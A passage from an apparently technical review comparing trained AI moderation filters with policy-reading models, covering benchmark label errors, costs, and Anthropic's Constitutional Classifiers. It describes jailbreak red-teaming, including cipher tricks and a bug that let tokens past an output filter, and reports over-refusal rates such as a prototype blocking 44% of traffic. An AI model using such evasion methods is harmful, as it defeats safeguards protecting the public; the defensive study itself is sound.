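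WildGuard's SafeRLHF score also shows why scores from different papers shouldn't be combined into one ranking. It is 64.2 here and 0.93 in Fatehkia and colleagues' table, although WildGuard's scores on BeaverTails and HarmBench are nearly the same in both papers. The two teams must have used different versions of SafeRLHF, different labels or different scoring.

### When the test labels are wrong

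All these comparisons treat the benchmark's label as correct. Suppose a filter has a true accuracy of a, and a share e of the test labels are wrong at random. The filter's verdict matches the label in two cases. Either both are right, which happens a(1 − e) of the time, or both are wrong, which happens (1 − a)e of the time. The measured accuracy is therefore

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

| True accuracy | No label errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
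|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 77% | 74% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 82% |
| 95% | 95% | 90.5% | 86% |
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 90% |

With 10% of labels wrong, a filter that is right 95% of the time appears to be right 86% of the time, and a perfect filter scores only 90%. If the errors are random, they multiply every gap between filters by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8 but the ranking stays the same.

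The ranking of two filters can change when some of their apparent errors come from using a different definition. Suppose a company's rule and a benchmark would label 100 out of 1,000 answers differently. Filter A learned the benchmark's definition and Filter B learned the company's. Each follows its own definition on all 100 disputed answers and is right on 90% of the other 900. On the benchmark, A scores 91% and B scores 81%. By the company's rule, B scores 91% and A scores 81%. A specification-trained filter is often in B's position on a public benchmark because it learned its definition from a different source.

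Benchmark labels are open to dispute. Three people labelled each item in the WildGuard test, and Rao and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful answers. The team removed items without a majority, then had GPT-4 label the rest and inspected the items where its label differed from the human one. Any corrections could therefore only move labels towards GPT-4's. This may slightly favour WildGuard, since GPT-4 also labelled most of its training data.

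### Are HaloGuard's misses really misses?

Astroware argues that most of HaloGuard's apparent misses are faults in the benchmarks. It reviewed 1,420 disagreements between HaloGuard and the benchmarks, using HaloGuard's own constitution as the standard, and decided the benchmark was wrong in 77% of the misses but only 3% of the false alarms. It suggests the difference arises because cautious annotators mark borderline prompts as harmful. Some of its examples are convincing, such as a request for a stand-up routine about women.

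Whether a label is correct can also depend on what the filter is for. HaloGuard is meant to detect requests for harmful help, so it scores insults aimed at the assistant near zero. Astroware therefore leaves out a separate toxicity benchmark, but it keeps ToxicChat, whose labels also concern toxicity. If HaloGuard passes an abusive message in ToxicChat, the review can count the label as a mistake even though the annotators applied their own definition correctly. Another of Astroware's examples, "Create 20 paraphrases of 'I hate you'", could be a harmless language exercise or material for a bully.

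Part of the corrected result is hard to reproduce. The false positive rate fell from 4.3% to 3.2%, although Astroware overturned few of the false alarms. Astroware attributes the fall to the relabelled prompts, which increase the number of harmless prompts. That number would have to grow by about 30% to explain the fall. The percentages in the review imply roughly 930 misses and 490 false alarms, and at that ratio it would grow by about 6%. Averaging across benchmarks may explain some of the difference.

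Astroware is probably right that, by its own definition, its raw miss rate of 9.5% is an overestimate. The corrected 3.1% reflects one reading of the rules. It shouldn't be compared with the other filters' raw scores, because Astroware corrected the labels only for its own models, and other filters may have passed the same jokes and language exercises.

### The experiment that would isolate the data source

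A fair test would hold the definition of harm, the base model and the amount of data fixed, and vary only the source of the text and the source of the labels. Each has two possible sources, so the experiment needs four training sets.

| | Labels from people | Labels from model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Collected text | Close to the first Llama Guard | The real-user prompts in WildGuard |
| Text generated from the specification | Close to ShieldGemma | SGM |

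A team could write one detailed specification and give it to both the human annotators and the model judges. It could collect 20,000 prompts with answers from real use, generate another 20,000 from the specification, and have the annotators and the judges each label both sets, which would give four training sets. Each training set should have the same share of violations and the same mix of topics and languages. The team would fine-tune the same small model on each set with the same settings, repeat each run with several random seeds, and use the same held-out examples to set every threshold.

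The test set should come from a third source, such as users of a different product, and be labeled by people who know the purpose of the specification. Otherwise, the filters trained on collected text would have the same advantage WildGuard and ShieldGemma have on their own tests. The team should also compare recall at a fixed false positive rate, since a filter that flags too much can still have a good average F1.

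A test set of about 870 items would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in accuracy between two filters that disagree on 10% of the items. Labelling the training sets would cost far more than labelling the test set, which may explain why no published study appears to have run the full experiment.

IBM's work on social bias is probably the closest to a controlled comparison. Nagireddy and colleagues trained filters on curated and on generated data for the same task, but the two datasets also differed in size, topics and use of paired examples. OpenAI's early trials are further from a controlled comparison because they added synthetic examples to public data instead of replacing it.

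## Comparison with models that read the specification at each decision

A company that uses a policy-conditioned model, which reads the rule with every message, doesn't need to label data or train a filter. This is attractive if the model applies an unfamiliar rule about as accurately as a trained filter applies the one rule it was trained on, and if each decision is cheap and fast enough.

### Learning to follow an unfamiliar rule

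Developers train these models on triples of a policy, a text and the correct verdict. If each text in the training data had the same verdict under every policy, the model could ignore the policy and still get every training example right. It would then give wrong verdicts when a company's rule differed from the usual one.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, designed their training data to prevent this. CoPE is Chakrabarti and Willner's own attempt at the cheap policy interpreter they had hoped for in 2024. They call the method contradictory example training, and it pairs the same text with policies that require different verdicts. For pork, the data might look like this:

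| Policy | Marshmallows made with gelatine | History of salt pork |
|---|---|---|
| Flag any mention of pork or pig products | Flag | Flag |
| Flag recipes that contain any pig product | Flag | Pass |
| Flag recipes that contain pork meat | Pass | Pass |

A model that ignored the policy could get at most two of the three verdicts right for either text.

The team wrote a moderate policy for each of seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, and then wrote four stricter or looser versions of that policy. For some areas it also made small changes to the definitions, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups. Each starting policy in those areas had about 15 to 25 variations, and the team relabelled the same texts under each one.

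The method only works if each policy gives one clear answer, because a model can settle ambiguous cases using its general sense of what is offensive. To find ambiguities, the team had Claude 3 Opus reword each policy without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labelled the same texts under both wordings, and people reviewed only the texts where the labels differed. They revised the policy and repeated the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 0.9.

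A company could use this check on any specification, including one for a trained filter. "Responses must not recommend pork" and "Answers may not suggest eating meat from pigs" look equivalent, but a model might flag gelatine under one and pass it under the other. The check would miss gelatine if the model passed it under both wordings.

CoPE is a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and it answers with a single token, 0 or 1. The table shows F1 scores from Chakrabarti and colleagues. Ethos is a public hate speech benchmark, and the other tests are the team's own.

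| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 73% | 80% |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84% | 84% | 74% | 82% |
| Toxicity | 90% | 75% | 49% | – |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 64% | 85% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 70% | 78% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 50% | 52% |

CoPE beats Llama 3.1, an ordinary chat model of similar size, by at least 10 points on every test, so the training clearly helps. Its advantage over GPT-4o is less certain. The team labelled its own tests the same way as the training data, and on Ethos the two models tie, with ShieldGemma only two points behind. The policies in the team's tests were new to CoPE but were variations on the seven areas it had trained on. The results therefore don't show how well it would apply a rule outside those areas, such as one about diet or employee locations.

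Other developers have tried to cover more kinds of rules. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes models trained on a large set of machine-written policies and on public safety data converted to the same format. The 8-billion-parameter version scored higher on average than GPT-4o mini across several safety benchmarks and DynaBench, the test set that accompanies the models. Roblox trained Roblox Guard 1.0 on more than 384,000 examples under many taxonomies, which exposes one model to many definitions of harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning about the policy in several steps before giving a verdict.

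Unfamiliar policies remain difficult. *LPG* (2026), a newer attempt to combine policy reasoning with speed, tested the 4-billion-parameter DynaGuard on DynaBench and measured 71.8% accuracy. It warns that even this figure may be too high, because DynaGuard trained on DynaBench data and may have learned the wording and order of its policies. *LPG* also uses a harder test, in which policies average 13.8 items and contain as many as 91, but only a few items apply to a given text.

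### SGM against prompted models

Fatehkia and colleagues compared SGM with seven open-weight chat models that had no special training in moderation. The models scored answers from SGM's test set both with one rule per prompt and with all the rules in a single prompt. The table gives the AUC for separating violations from compliant answers. For SGM, the first column gives the results for separate filters and the second gives those for the joint filter.

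| Model | One rule at a time | All rules together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| SGM (RoBERTa) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SGM (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Every prompted model did worse when it scored all the rules at once, and Gemma 2 27B fell from 0.92 to 0.77. A company with 17 rules would have to choose between making 17 calls for each answer and accepting a clear loss of accuracy. SGM's joint filter scores all 17 in one pass without that loss. The last row also shows the effect of training on a single base model, since Gemma 2 2B reached at most 0.82 when prompted.

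The gap between 0.92 and 0.99 is harder to interpret because the prompted models had less information than the judges whose labels they had to match. The models' prompts included the short rule, the answer and a generic scale, but not the judges' rubric, the user's question or the option to answer "not applicable".

Each omission can turn a reasonable verdict into an error. Without the question, a model can't tell that "Yes, two tablespoons is plenty" recommends lard. On the generic scale, 3 means "neutral or unclear alignment", which seems a sensible score under a pork rule for an answer about bank payments, but SGM labels that answer 5. This mismatch affects the average error more than the AUC, since a 3 still ranks above most violations. A smaller problem for the AUC is that whole-number scores produce many ties between violations and compliant answers. Each tie counts as only half right,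 and SGM's decimal scores rarely tie.

Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 72B, the prompted models with the highest scores in the table's two columns, were also two of the three judges. Where their outputs differ from the labels, they differ partly from scores the same models produced under a fuller prompt. SGM had trained on thousands of labels from the same panel. The experiment shows that a small filter can reproduce a panel's verdicts much better than a large model working from a one-sentence rule. A fair test of the two approaches would give the prompted models the rubric and the question, and use human labels.

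### PAMBench

Fatehkia and colleagues built PAMBench to test PAM, the revised version. It covers four of the rules: suitability for under-13s, respect for vegans, cultural alignment and medical advice. Each rule has between several hundred and just over a thousand prompt-answer pairs with human scores.

According to the abstract, PAM's filters outperform both safety filters and policy-conditioned models on PAMBench. The claims in the introduction are more cautious. Compared with ordinary language models that receive the policy in a prompt, PAM does better on under-13s and vegans and about as well on medical advice, and it is "competitive" on cultural alignment. On most benchmarks, its results are comparable to or better than those of models trained to reason about policies.

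PAM filters also agree with people almost as closely as people agree with each other. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when their scores have little in common. The best PAM filter averaged 0.624, compared with 0.630 between human annotators. Its mean absolute error was lower than the average annotator's, but this doesn't mean that it applies the rules better than people do, because PAM trains its filters on the average of several judges' scores, and averages tend to avoid the stray high and low scores that individuals give. An ICC of 0.63 means that the annotators often disagreed, so even a filter that followed the rules perfectly would have a substantial error on this test.

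PAM was trained on data for these four rules, while the models it was compared with were given only the text of each policy. The comparison is fair for a company whose rules rarely change. DynaBench instead tests how well a model applies varied policies. Each of its 500 examples comes with its own policy, so a PAM filter would have to be retrained for each one.

### Why reading the policy takes longer

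Fatehkia and colleagues report that PAM is 5 to 100 times faster than models that reason about the policy. Some of the difference comes from the amount of text and the size of the model. Processing a text takes computation roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Suppose a 2.6-billion-parameter filter reads an exchange of 500 tokens, while a 9-billion-parameter model reads the same exchange and a 1,200-token policy. The ratio is

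(9 × 1,700) / (2.6 × 500) ≈ 12

If the policy comes first in the prompt and doesn't change, the server can store its computation for the policy and reuse it for later messages. The ratio then falls to about 9/2.6, or 3.5, so reading the policy need not take most of the compute.

Written reasoning can add much more delay, because a model generates its output one token at a time. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, found that DeepSeek-v3.1 took an average of 9.7 seconds to respond on moderation tasks without its thinking mode and 70 seconds with it.

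CoPE avoids the delay by writing only one token, and its developers, Chakrabarti and colleagues, report a response time below 200 milliseconds on an A100, an older data-centre graphics processor. That may still be too slow for real-time filtering, which they say models slower than 100 milliseconds can't support. *LPG* measured 258 milliseconds for the 4-billion-parameter DynaGuard. Either delay would probably be acceptable for a single check before an assistant answers, but a streaming filter that rechecks an answer every few words would repeat it many times.

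### BARRED's four tasks

Mazza and Levi provide the most direct comparison of the two approaches on custom rules. They gave each rule to several general models and to two models built to apply a developer's criteria, gpt-oss-safeguard and the smaller Glider, then compared these models with filters fine-tuned on BARRED's generated data. The figures are accuracies on the human-made tests.

| Model | Repetition | Privacy | Research plans | Health advice |
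|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Glider | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen 14B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen 3B | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

In their ICML abstract, Mazza and Levi claim that their small models "consistently outperform" leading proprietary models, including reasoning models. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano nearly does, beating every prompted model on three tasks and tying with GPT-5-mini on privacy. The fine-tuned Qwen 14B ties with the best prompted model on two tasks and trails it by one or two points on the other two. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen trails the best prompted model on all four.

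Most of GPT-4.1-nano's leads are small. It beats GPT-5-mini by about three examples out of 158 on repetition and two out of 164 on research plans. On health advice, it beats GPT-4.1 by four points, or eight examples out of 200. If exactly one of the two models was right on each of 20 examples, and GPT-4.1-nano was right on 14 of them, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 12% of the time. Its 16-point lead over GPT-5-mini on health advice is far too large to be due to chance.

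The results are more convincing as evidence that a small filter can match a much larger model. After fine-tuning, Qwen 14B matched GPT-5-mini or came within two points of it on three tasks, and scored well above it on the fourth. It also beat gpt-oss-safeguard on all four. However, the repetition and privacy rules are each a single sentence, and gpt-oss-safeguard might have done better with longer policies, as it did in Park and colleagues' tests.

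### How a student can beat its teacher

On health advice, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.89, while GPT-5-mini, which wrote the training examples for these filters and checked their labels, scored 0.73. GPT-4.1-nano already scored 0.80 on this task before fine-tuning, but that can't fully explain the gap, because fine-tuning also raised Qwen 14B from 0.60, below GPT-5-mini's score, to 0.85.

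Writing an example to fit a label is often easier than labelling someone else's text. For example, GPT-5-mini can write about vaccines without giving advice by explaining how an ingredient works and leaving out any recommendation. To label an existing paragraph about diet and diabetes, it has to decide where information ends and advice begins. BARRED also discards examples that its judges reject, so the filter learns mostly from cases that GPT-5-mini handles consistently. Random mistakes in the remaining labels partly cancel out during training.

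The balance of labels may also help. BARRED requests equal numbers of violations and permitted examples, which makes the filter less likely to favour either verdict. A prompted model can strongly favour one verdict. For example, on a balanced test, a model that caught all the health advice but also flagged 54% of the other texts would have an accuracy of 73%. Mazza and Levi report only accuracy, so it is unclear whether GPT-5-mini's errors follow this pattern.

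The filter would still learn any mistake that GPT-5-mini makes consistently. On the other three tasks, the best student scored within two points of its teacher, which is probably more typical.

### When the rules allow what models usually flag

Custom rules can also permit content that a general model would normally treat as harmful. The GMP benchmark tests this with 2,000 English texts and four sets of rules, each for a different setting. Anything a set doesn't forbid is allowed. For instance, the rules for shopping reviews forbid all insults, while the rules for live chat at video game tournaments forbid insults about gender but allow most others.

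Dong and colleagues found that models did worse on the tournament chat. GPT-4.1's precision fell from 0.72 on shopping reviews to 0.51, so about half of its flags were wrong. They suggest that safety training has taught models to react to offensive words even when the rule allows those words. This would be the reverse of the pork lasagna problem, where a model passes something the rule forbids because it is normally acceptable.

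However, precision also falls when violations are rarer, and the tournament rules forbid much less. General insults are the most common kind of content in the benchmark, with 591 instances. They count as violations in shopping reviews but not in tournament chat. Suppose 45% of the texts broke the shopping rules and GPT-4.1 caught 80% of them. A precision of 0.72 would then imply a false positive rate of about 25%. If only 25% of the texts broke the tournament rules, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of

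(0.25 × 0.80) / (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.52

These shares are guesses, but they show that the whole fall could occur without any change in how well the model follows rules. A better test of Dong and colleagues' explanation would compare false positive rates on the texts that only the shopping rules forbid.

Adding two worked examples to the prompt helped modestly, raising the average F1 on changing rules by 0.03 across six models, and by 0.07 on the rules for a programming forum. The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. Dong and colleagues advise against it for rule-based moderation, mainly because it lowered scores on a separate task of listing every violation in a text. On the changing rules, it raised DeepSeek-v3.1's F1 from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55.

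The labels may also contain errors, because three language models, including DeepSeek-v3.1 itself, supplied them, and people decided only the cases where all three disagreed. If models do often fail to accept permitted insults, some of the labels will contain the same mistake.

A specification-trained filter can also have this problem, because its judges have had the same kind of safety training. But the developer can look for wrong labels before deploying the filter, and relabel the data with a clearer rubric.

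### The break-even volume

Training a filter costs money at the start and saves money on each decision. If training costs C and each decision costs s less than it would with a policy-conditioned model, the filter pays for itself after

N = C / s

decisions. The compute for training is a small part of C. The larger SGM filter took 44 hours on an H100, which at $3 an hour comes to $132. Labelling took about 11 million judgements. If each used 1,000 tokens at $0.40 per million, the labelling would have cost about $4,400, or 33 times as much. A company with only one rule would need far fewer judgements, and most of its costs would be staff time for reviewing prompts and correcting errors.

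Suppose a company spends $1,000 on computing and $5,000 on staff time, so C is $6,000. Its policy has 1,200 tokens and a typical exchange has 500. The filter reads only the exchange and costs $10 per million decisions. The two reasoning models write 300 tokens before each verdict. The prices below are illustrative.

| Policy-conditioned model | Cost per million decisions | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
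| Large general model with reasoning | $5,800 | 1.0 million |
| Mid-sized moderation model with reasoning | $290 | 21 million |
| Small moderation model with a one-token answer | $85 | 80 million |

How soon a trained filter recovers its cost depends mostly on which policy-conditioned model the company would otherwise use. It would do so quickly if it replaced a large general model, but might take years if it replaced a small one like CoPE. Caching the processed policy between messages would raise the break-even volume further.

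The filter's price per decision also leaves out a fixed cost that matters at low volumes. A server rented at $0.50 an hour costs $4,380 a year if it runs all the time, which is as much as the filter saves over the mid-sized model on about 16 million decisions.

Each change to the rule requires retraining the filter. If the filter saves s per decision over V decisions a year, and is retrained r times a year at a cost of R each time, the net saving is Vs − rR a year. At 50 million decisions a year, the filter saves $14,000 over the mid-sized model before retraining costs. If each change costs $1,500 for new data, training and testing, four changes a year reduce the saving to $8,000, which covers the initial cost in nine months. Ten changes a year would cost $15,000, more than the filter saves.

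Errors can matter as much as computing. If a wrong verdict costs the company e on average, and the filter's error rate is lower by d, the formula becomes

N = C / (s + ed)

If each error costs one cent and the filter is right two percentage points more often than the mid-sized model, the break-even volume falls from 21 million to about 12.5 million. If the filter is wrong three points more often, it never pays for itself. Many of the gaps in BARRED's results are about this size, which is too small for its tests to measure reliably, so a company close to the break-even volume should spend more on testing before it spends anything on training.

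### Choosing between them

Reading the policy at each decision suits a rule that is new or often revised, since an edit takes effect immediately. It also suits a service whose many customers each write their own rules, because few of them will have enough traffic to justify a separate filter. Training a filter suits a stable rule with heavy traffic, or an application where a delay of a few hundred milliseconds is too long. Training also has an advantage when an application must check many rules at once, judging by how much the prompted models' performance dropped in SGM's test.

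A company can launch with a policy-conditioned model, revise the policy as real messages expose gaps, and train a filter once the wording is stable. By then it will also have real messages for the training and test sets.

It can also use both, with the filter scoring every message and the policy-conditioned model deciding only those that score close to the threshold. If 10% of messages go to the mid-sized model in the table, the combination costs $39 per million decisions and keeps about 90% of the saving. A change to the rule still requires retraining the filter, because the second model never receives messages that the filter misclassifies with scores far from the threshold.

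## Constitutional Classifiers and resistance to attack

Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers, a set of specification-trained filters for its Claude models, to withstand persistent attackers. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon, for example, may rewrite the request hundreds of times until one version gets through.

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks in the field of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A universal jailbreak is a prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They argue that these jailbreaks are the main danger for CBRN weapons because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong.

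### The harmful and harmless categories

Sharma and colleagues publish the constitution for their chemical-weapons classifiers. The harmful part is short and covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising the chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and getting around controls on their sale. The harmless part is much longer and has three groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
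| Harmless chemistry | The chemistry of cooking; common medicines; school laboratory work |
| Harmful, but not chemistry | Phishing scams; counterfeit money; fake IDs |
| Harmless and not chemistry | Gardening advice; purifying natural gas; release systems for a computer program |

Phishing counts as "harmless" here because these classifiers are meant to detect only one kind of harm. Without such examples, they might learn to flag anything that sounds criminal. Some entries in the third group share words such as "purifying" and "release" with the harmful part, so they serve the same purpose as the look-alikes in HaloGuard, an open filter modelled on this work.

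Including the examples generated from the harmless part improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. Harmless examples help a filter catch attacks by allowing a lower threshold. Developers set the threshold so that the filter flags few harmless queries. If ordinary chemistry questions get high scores, the threshold has to be high too, and more attacks score below it. Leaving out any one of the three groups also made the classifiers worse.

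This is more direct evidence for detailed specifications than the tests with policy-conditioned models, because Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers each time. But they removed training examples along with the categories, so the result doesn't show what a longer specification would add if the amount of data stayed the same.

### Generated examples and a benign pool

The generator was a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to be useful but not to refuse harmful requests. It wrote queries for each category of the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals.

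The team then multiplied the examples by changing their form but not their meaning. It translated and paraphrased them, varied the system prompt, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combined these changes. More kinds of variation generally made the classifiers more robust, as did more data and larger models.

For an early prototype, the team also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones. The team dropped these from the later version because the supposedly benign examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisier.

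The last ingredient is a fixed set of benign queries, which a contractor produced for Anthropic without using its users' conversations. Mazza and Levi cite the work as an example of mixing synthetic data with curated safety datasets. This is only loosely true, because the fixed set contains only harmless text and the generation process produces all the harmful examples. If all the machine-written examples were harmful, the classifiers could develop the same fault as the bank's off-topic filter, where machine-written style predicted a violation. The harmless half of the constitution reduces that risk by adding permitted machine-written text.

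Classifiers built on a model with no safety training also did better than those built on a finished assistant. Sharma and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already shaped what the assistant classified as harmful. For example, it might flag every discussion of explosives even when the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

### Stopping an answer partway

The input classifier is given a template that describes the task, includes the conversation and ends with an unfinished statement, which the classifier completes by labeling the conversation harmful or not. It also blocks any attempt to teach Claude a cipher or private language, including some innocent puzzles, because a coded answer might get past the output classifier.

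The output classifier is a streaming filter that estimates, after each token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer of T tokens with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimises

L = λ · L_NTP + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ), for k = 1 to T

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of harm after k tokens, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, which is small when pₖ is close to y. L_NTP is the ordinary language-model loss, which has weight λ and discourages overfitting.

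The simplest choice for pₖ is the classifier's score sₖ at that token. But the application can't undo a decision to stop, so the highest score so far is a better match for what the user experiences. Training on the highest score alone can be unstable because only one token gets corrected at a time. Sharma and colleagues therefore blend the two:

pₖ = (1 − ω) · sₖ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₖ)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Suppose a harmless answer gets scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. At the start of training, only the 0.8 receives a large penalty. At the end, the three values of pₖ are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, so the same spike is penalized heavily twice. The second penalty accounts for the third token, which would also be lost if the answer were stopped at the second.

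A streaming filter can also stop an answer too late. In a check on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the system blocked 96.7%. The team took the answers that the output classifier had blocked and cut each one off where the classifier would have stopped it. Of these, 117 already contained harmful information. That is about 1.2% of all attempts, on top of the 3.3% that the system didn't block.

### The bug bounty

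In the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 outside applicants to try to break the prototype, and about 183 actively participated over two months. They were offered up to $15,000 per report for getting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the prototype, to answer ten CBRN questions. The team used usage logs and surveys to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The commonly quoted figure of "more than 3,000 hours" is the bottom of that range.

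To grade the attempts, the team had helpful-only models answer each question and turned the answers into a list of key facts. An attacker's answer passed if it earned at least half the points of a typical helpful-only answer.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When an answer had to match the full detail of the helpful-only model, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best participant passed on six across all their reports. One report that had looked like a universal jailbreak depended on a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

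Writing on his weblog, Willison (2025) objected to the target. A jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps, he argued, and the nine reports support him. Sharma and colleagues offer a rough model of why partial success may not be enough. Suppose each step of a weapons project succeeds 95% of the time with full instructions and 50% of the time with partial ones. An attacker as good as their best participant would get full instructions for 60% of the steps and partial ones for the rest, so an average step succeeds with probability

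0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from 0.95⁵⁰, about 8%, to 0.77⁵⁰, about 0.0002%. However, in this model, one failed step ends the project. Real people can try again or ask a follow-up question, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, so the true reduction would be smaller.

The larger problem is that the prototype was unusable, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Blocking that much traffic should make a filter hard to break.

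The team later reran a random tenth of the attackers' prompts on several versions of the system. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time on the helpful-only model and 14% on a model with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding both the input and output classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because many participants had reworded the questions until they no longer asked for anything very harmful.

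### The automated test

For the second test, Sharma and colleagues built a version that a company could deploy. They narrowed the constitution to chemical weapons, expanded its section on harmless content, and trained the classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers then combined known jailbreak techniques into about 10,000 prompts targeting ten chemical-weapons questions, and removed prompts that failed even on a helpful-only model. A subset of 5,681 used techniques absent from the training variations. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and no single technique got answers to all ten questions.

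Attackers could not respond to the classifiers' verdicts in this test, although the team wrote some of the prompts to get past classifiers. The team chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in its jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives, so the 4.4% may be slightly optimistic.

In a sample of 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic describes the rise as not statistically significant, but adding a filter can only add refusals, so the increase is real. Its size is uncertain because, with only 19 cases, the margin of error is about 0.17 points either way.

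An average over all traffic also hides where the refusals fall.

| Harmless queries | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public set of chatbot logs | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science exam | 26% |

A chemist would find this filter much more obstructive than the average user. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer exam questions at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem is that a small model can't interpret advanced chemistry. The constitution's scope also matters. With the broader CBRN constitution, the same improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

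The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. Most of the increase came from processing prompts, because inputs in the team's sample averaged about 19,300 tokens and outputs about 600.

Sharma and colleagues also compared the classifiers with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to act as a filter with and without written reasoning or 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less. As in SGM's comparison, the prompted models were given less information. The basic prompt defines the harm as information "useful for causing widespread harm via chemical weapons" and leaves out the constitution's lists.

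### The public demonstration

In the third test, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week in February 2025 trying to get eight chemical-weapons questions past the classifiers. The 339 participants who answered at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it between them. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

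The system that withstood thousands of hours of attack in the bug bounty refused 44% of traffic, while the version with an acceptable refusal rate failed within a week. The comparison isn't exact, because the demonstration was easier for attackers in two ways. Attackers could see immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could retrain them and investigate people who kept triggering them.

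### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes that make the system cheaper and probably harder to defeat.

The first change is to classify the prompt and answer together. An output filter that doesn't receive the prompt can misclassify the answer, and attackers had learned to exploit this. The new exchange classifier scores the prompt first, then scores the prompt and answer together as the answer is generated. It needed no new training because the existing input classifier could already do this.

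The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the previous pair, so the second change was a cascade. A small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because the small classifier escalates conversations rather than refusing them.

The third change replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses calculations that Claude performs anyway. As Claude processes each token, its layers produce activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. The probe multiplies the activations aₜ at token t by learned weights w and adds a constant b:

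zₜ = w · aₜ + b

A high zₜ indicates harm. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average zₜ over 16 tokens, so one odd word can't trigger the probe. They also weight each token's loss in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ/τ), where z̄ₜ is the average and τ is a constant.

The weighting helps with streaming classification, where a harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences but the training label covers the whole answer. Equal weights would penalize the probe for giving those sentences low scores. Under this weighting, low-scoring tokens count for little, so the probe's score can stay low until the harm appears. In a harmless answer, any high-scoring token counts for a lot, which discourages false alarms.

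A probe takes almost no compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that one for a 27-billion-parameter open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe and a separate classifier also make different mistakes, so they work well together. In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the decision is based on a weighted average of their scores (55% probe, 45% classifier). Using a probe requires access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a model through an API can't use one.

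### Comparing the four systems

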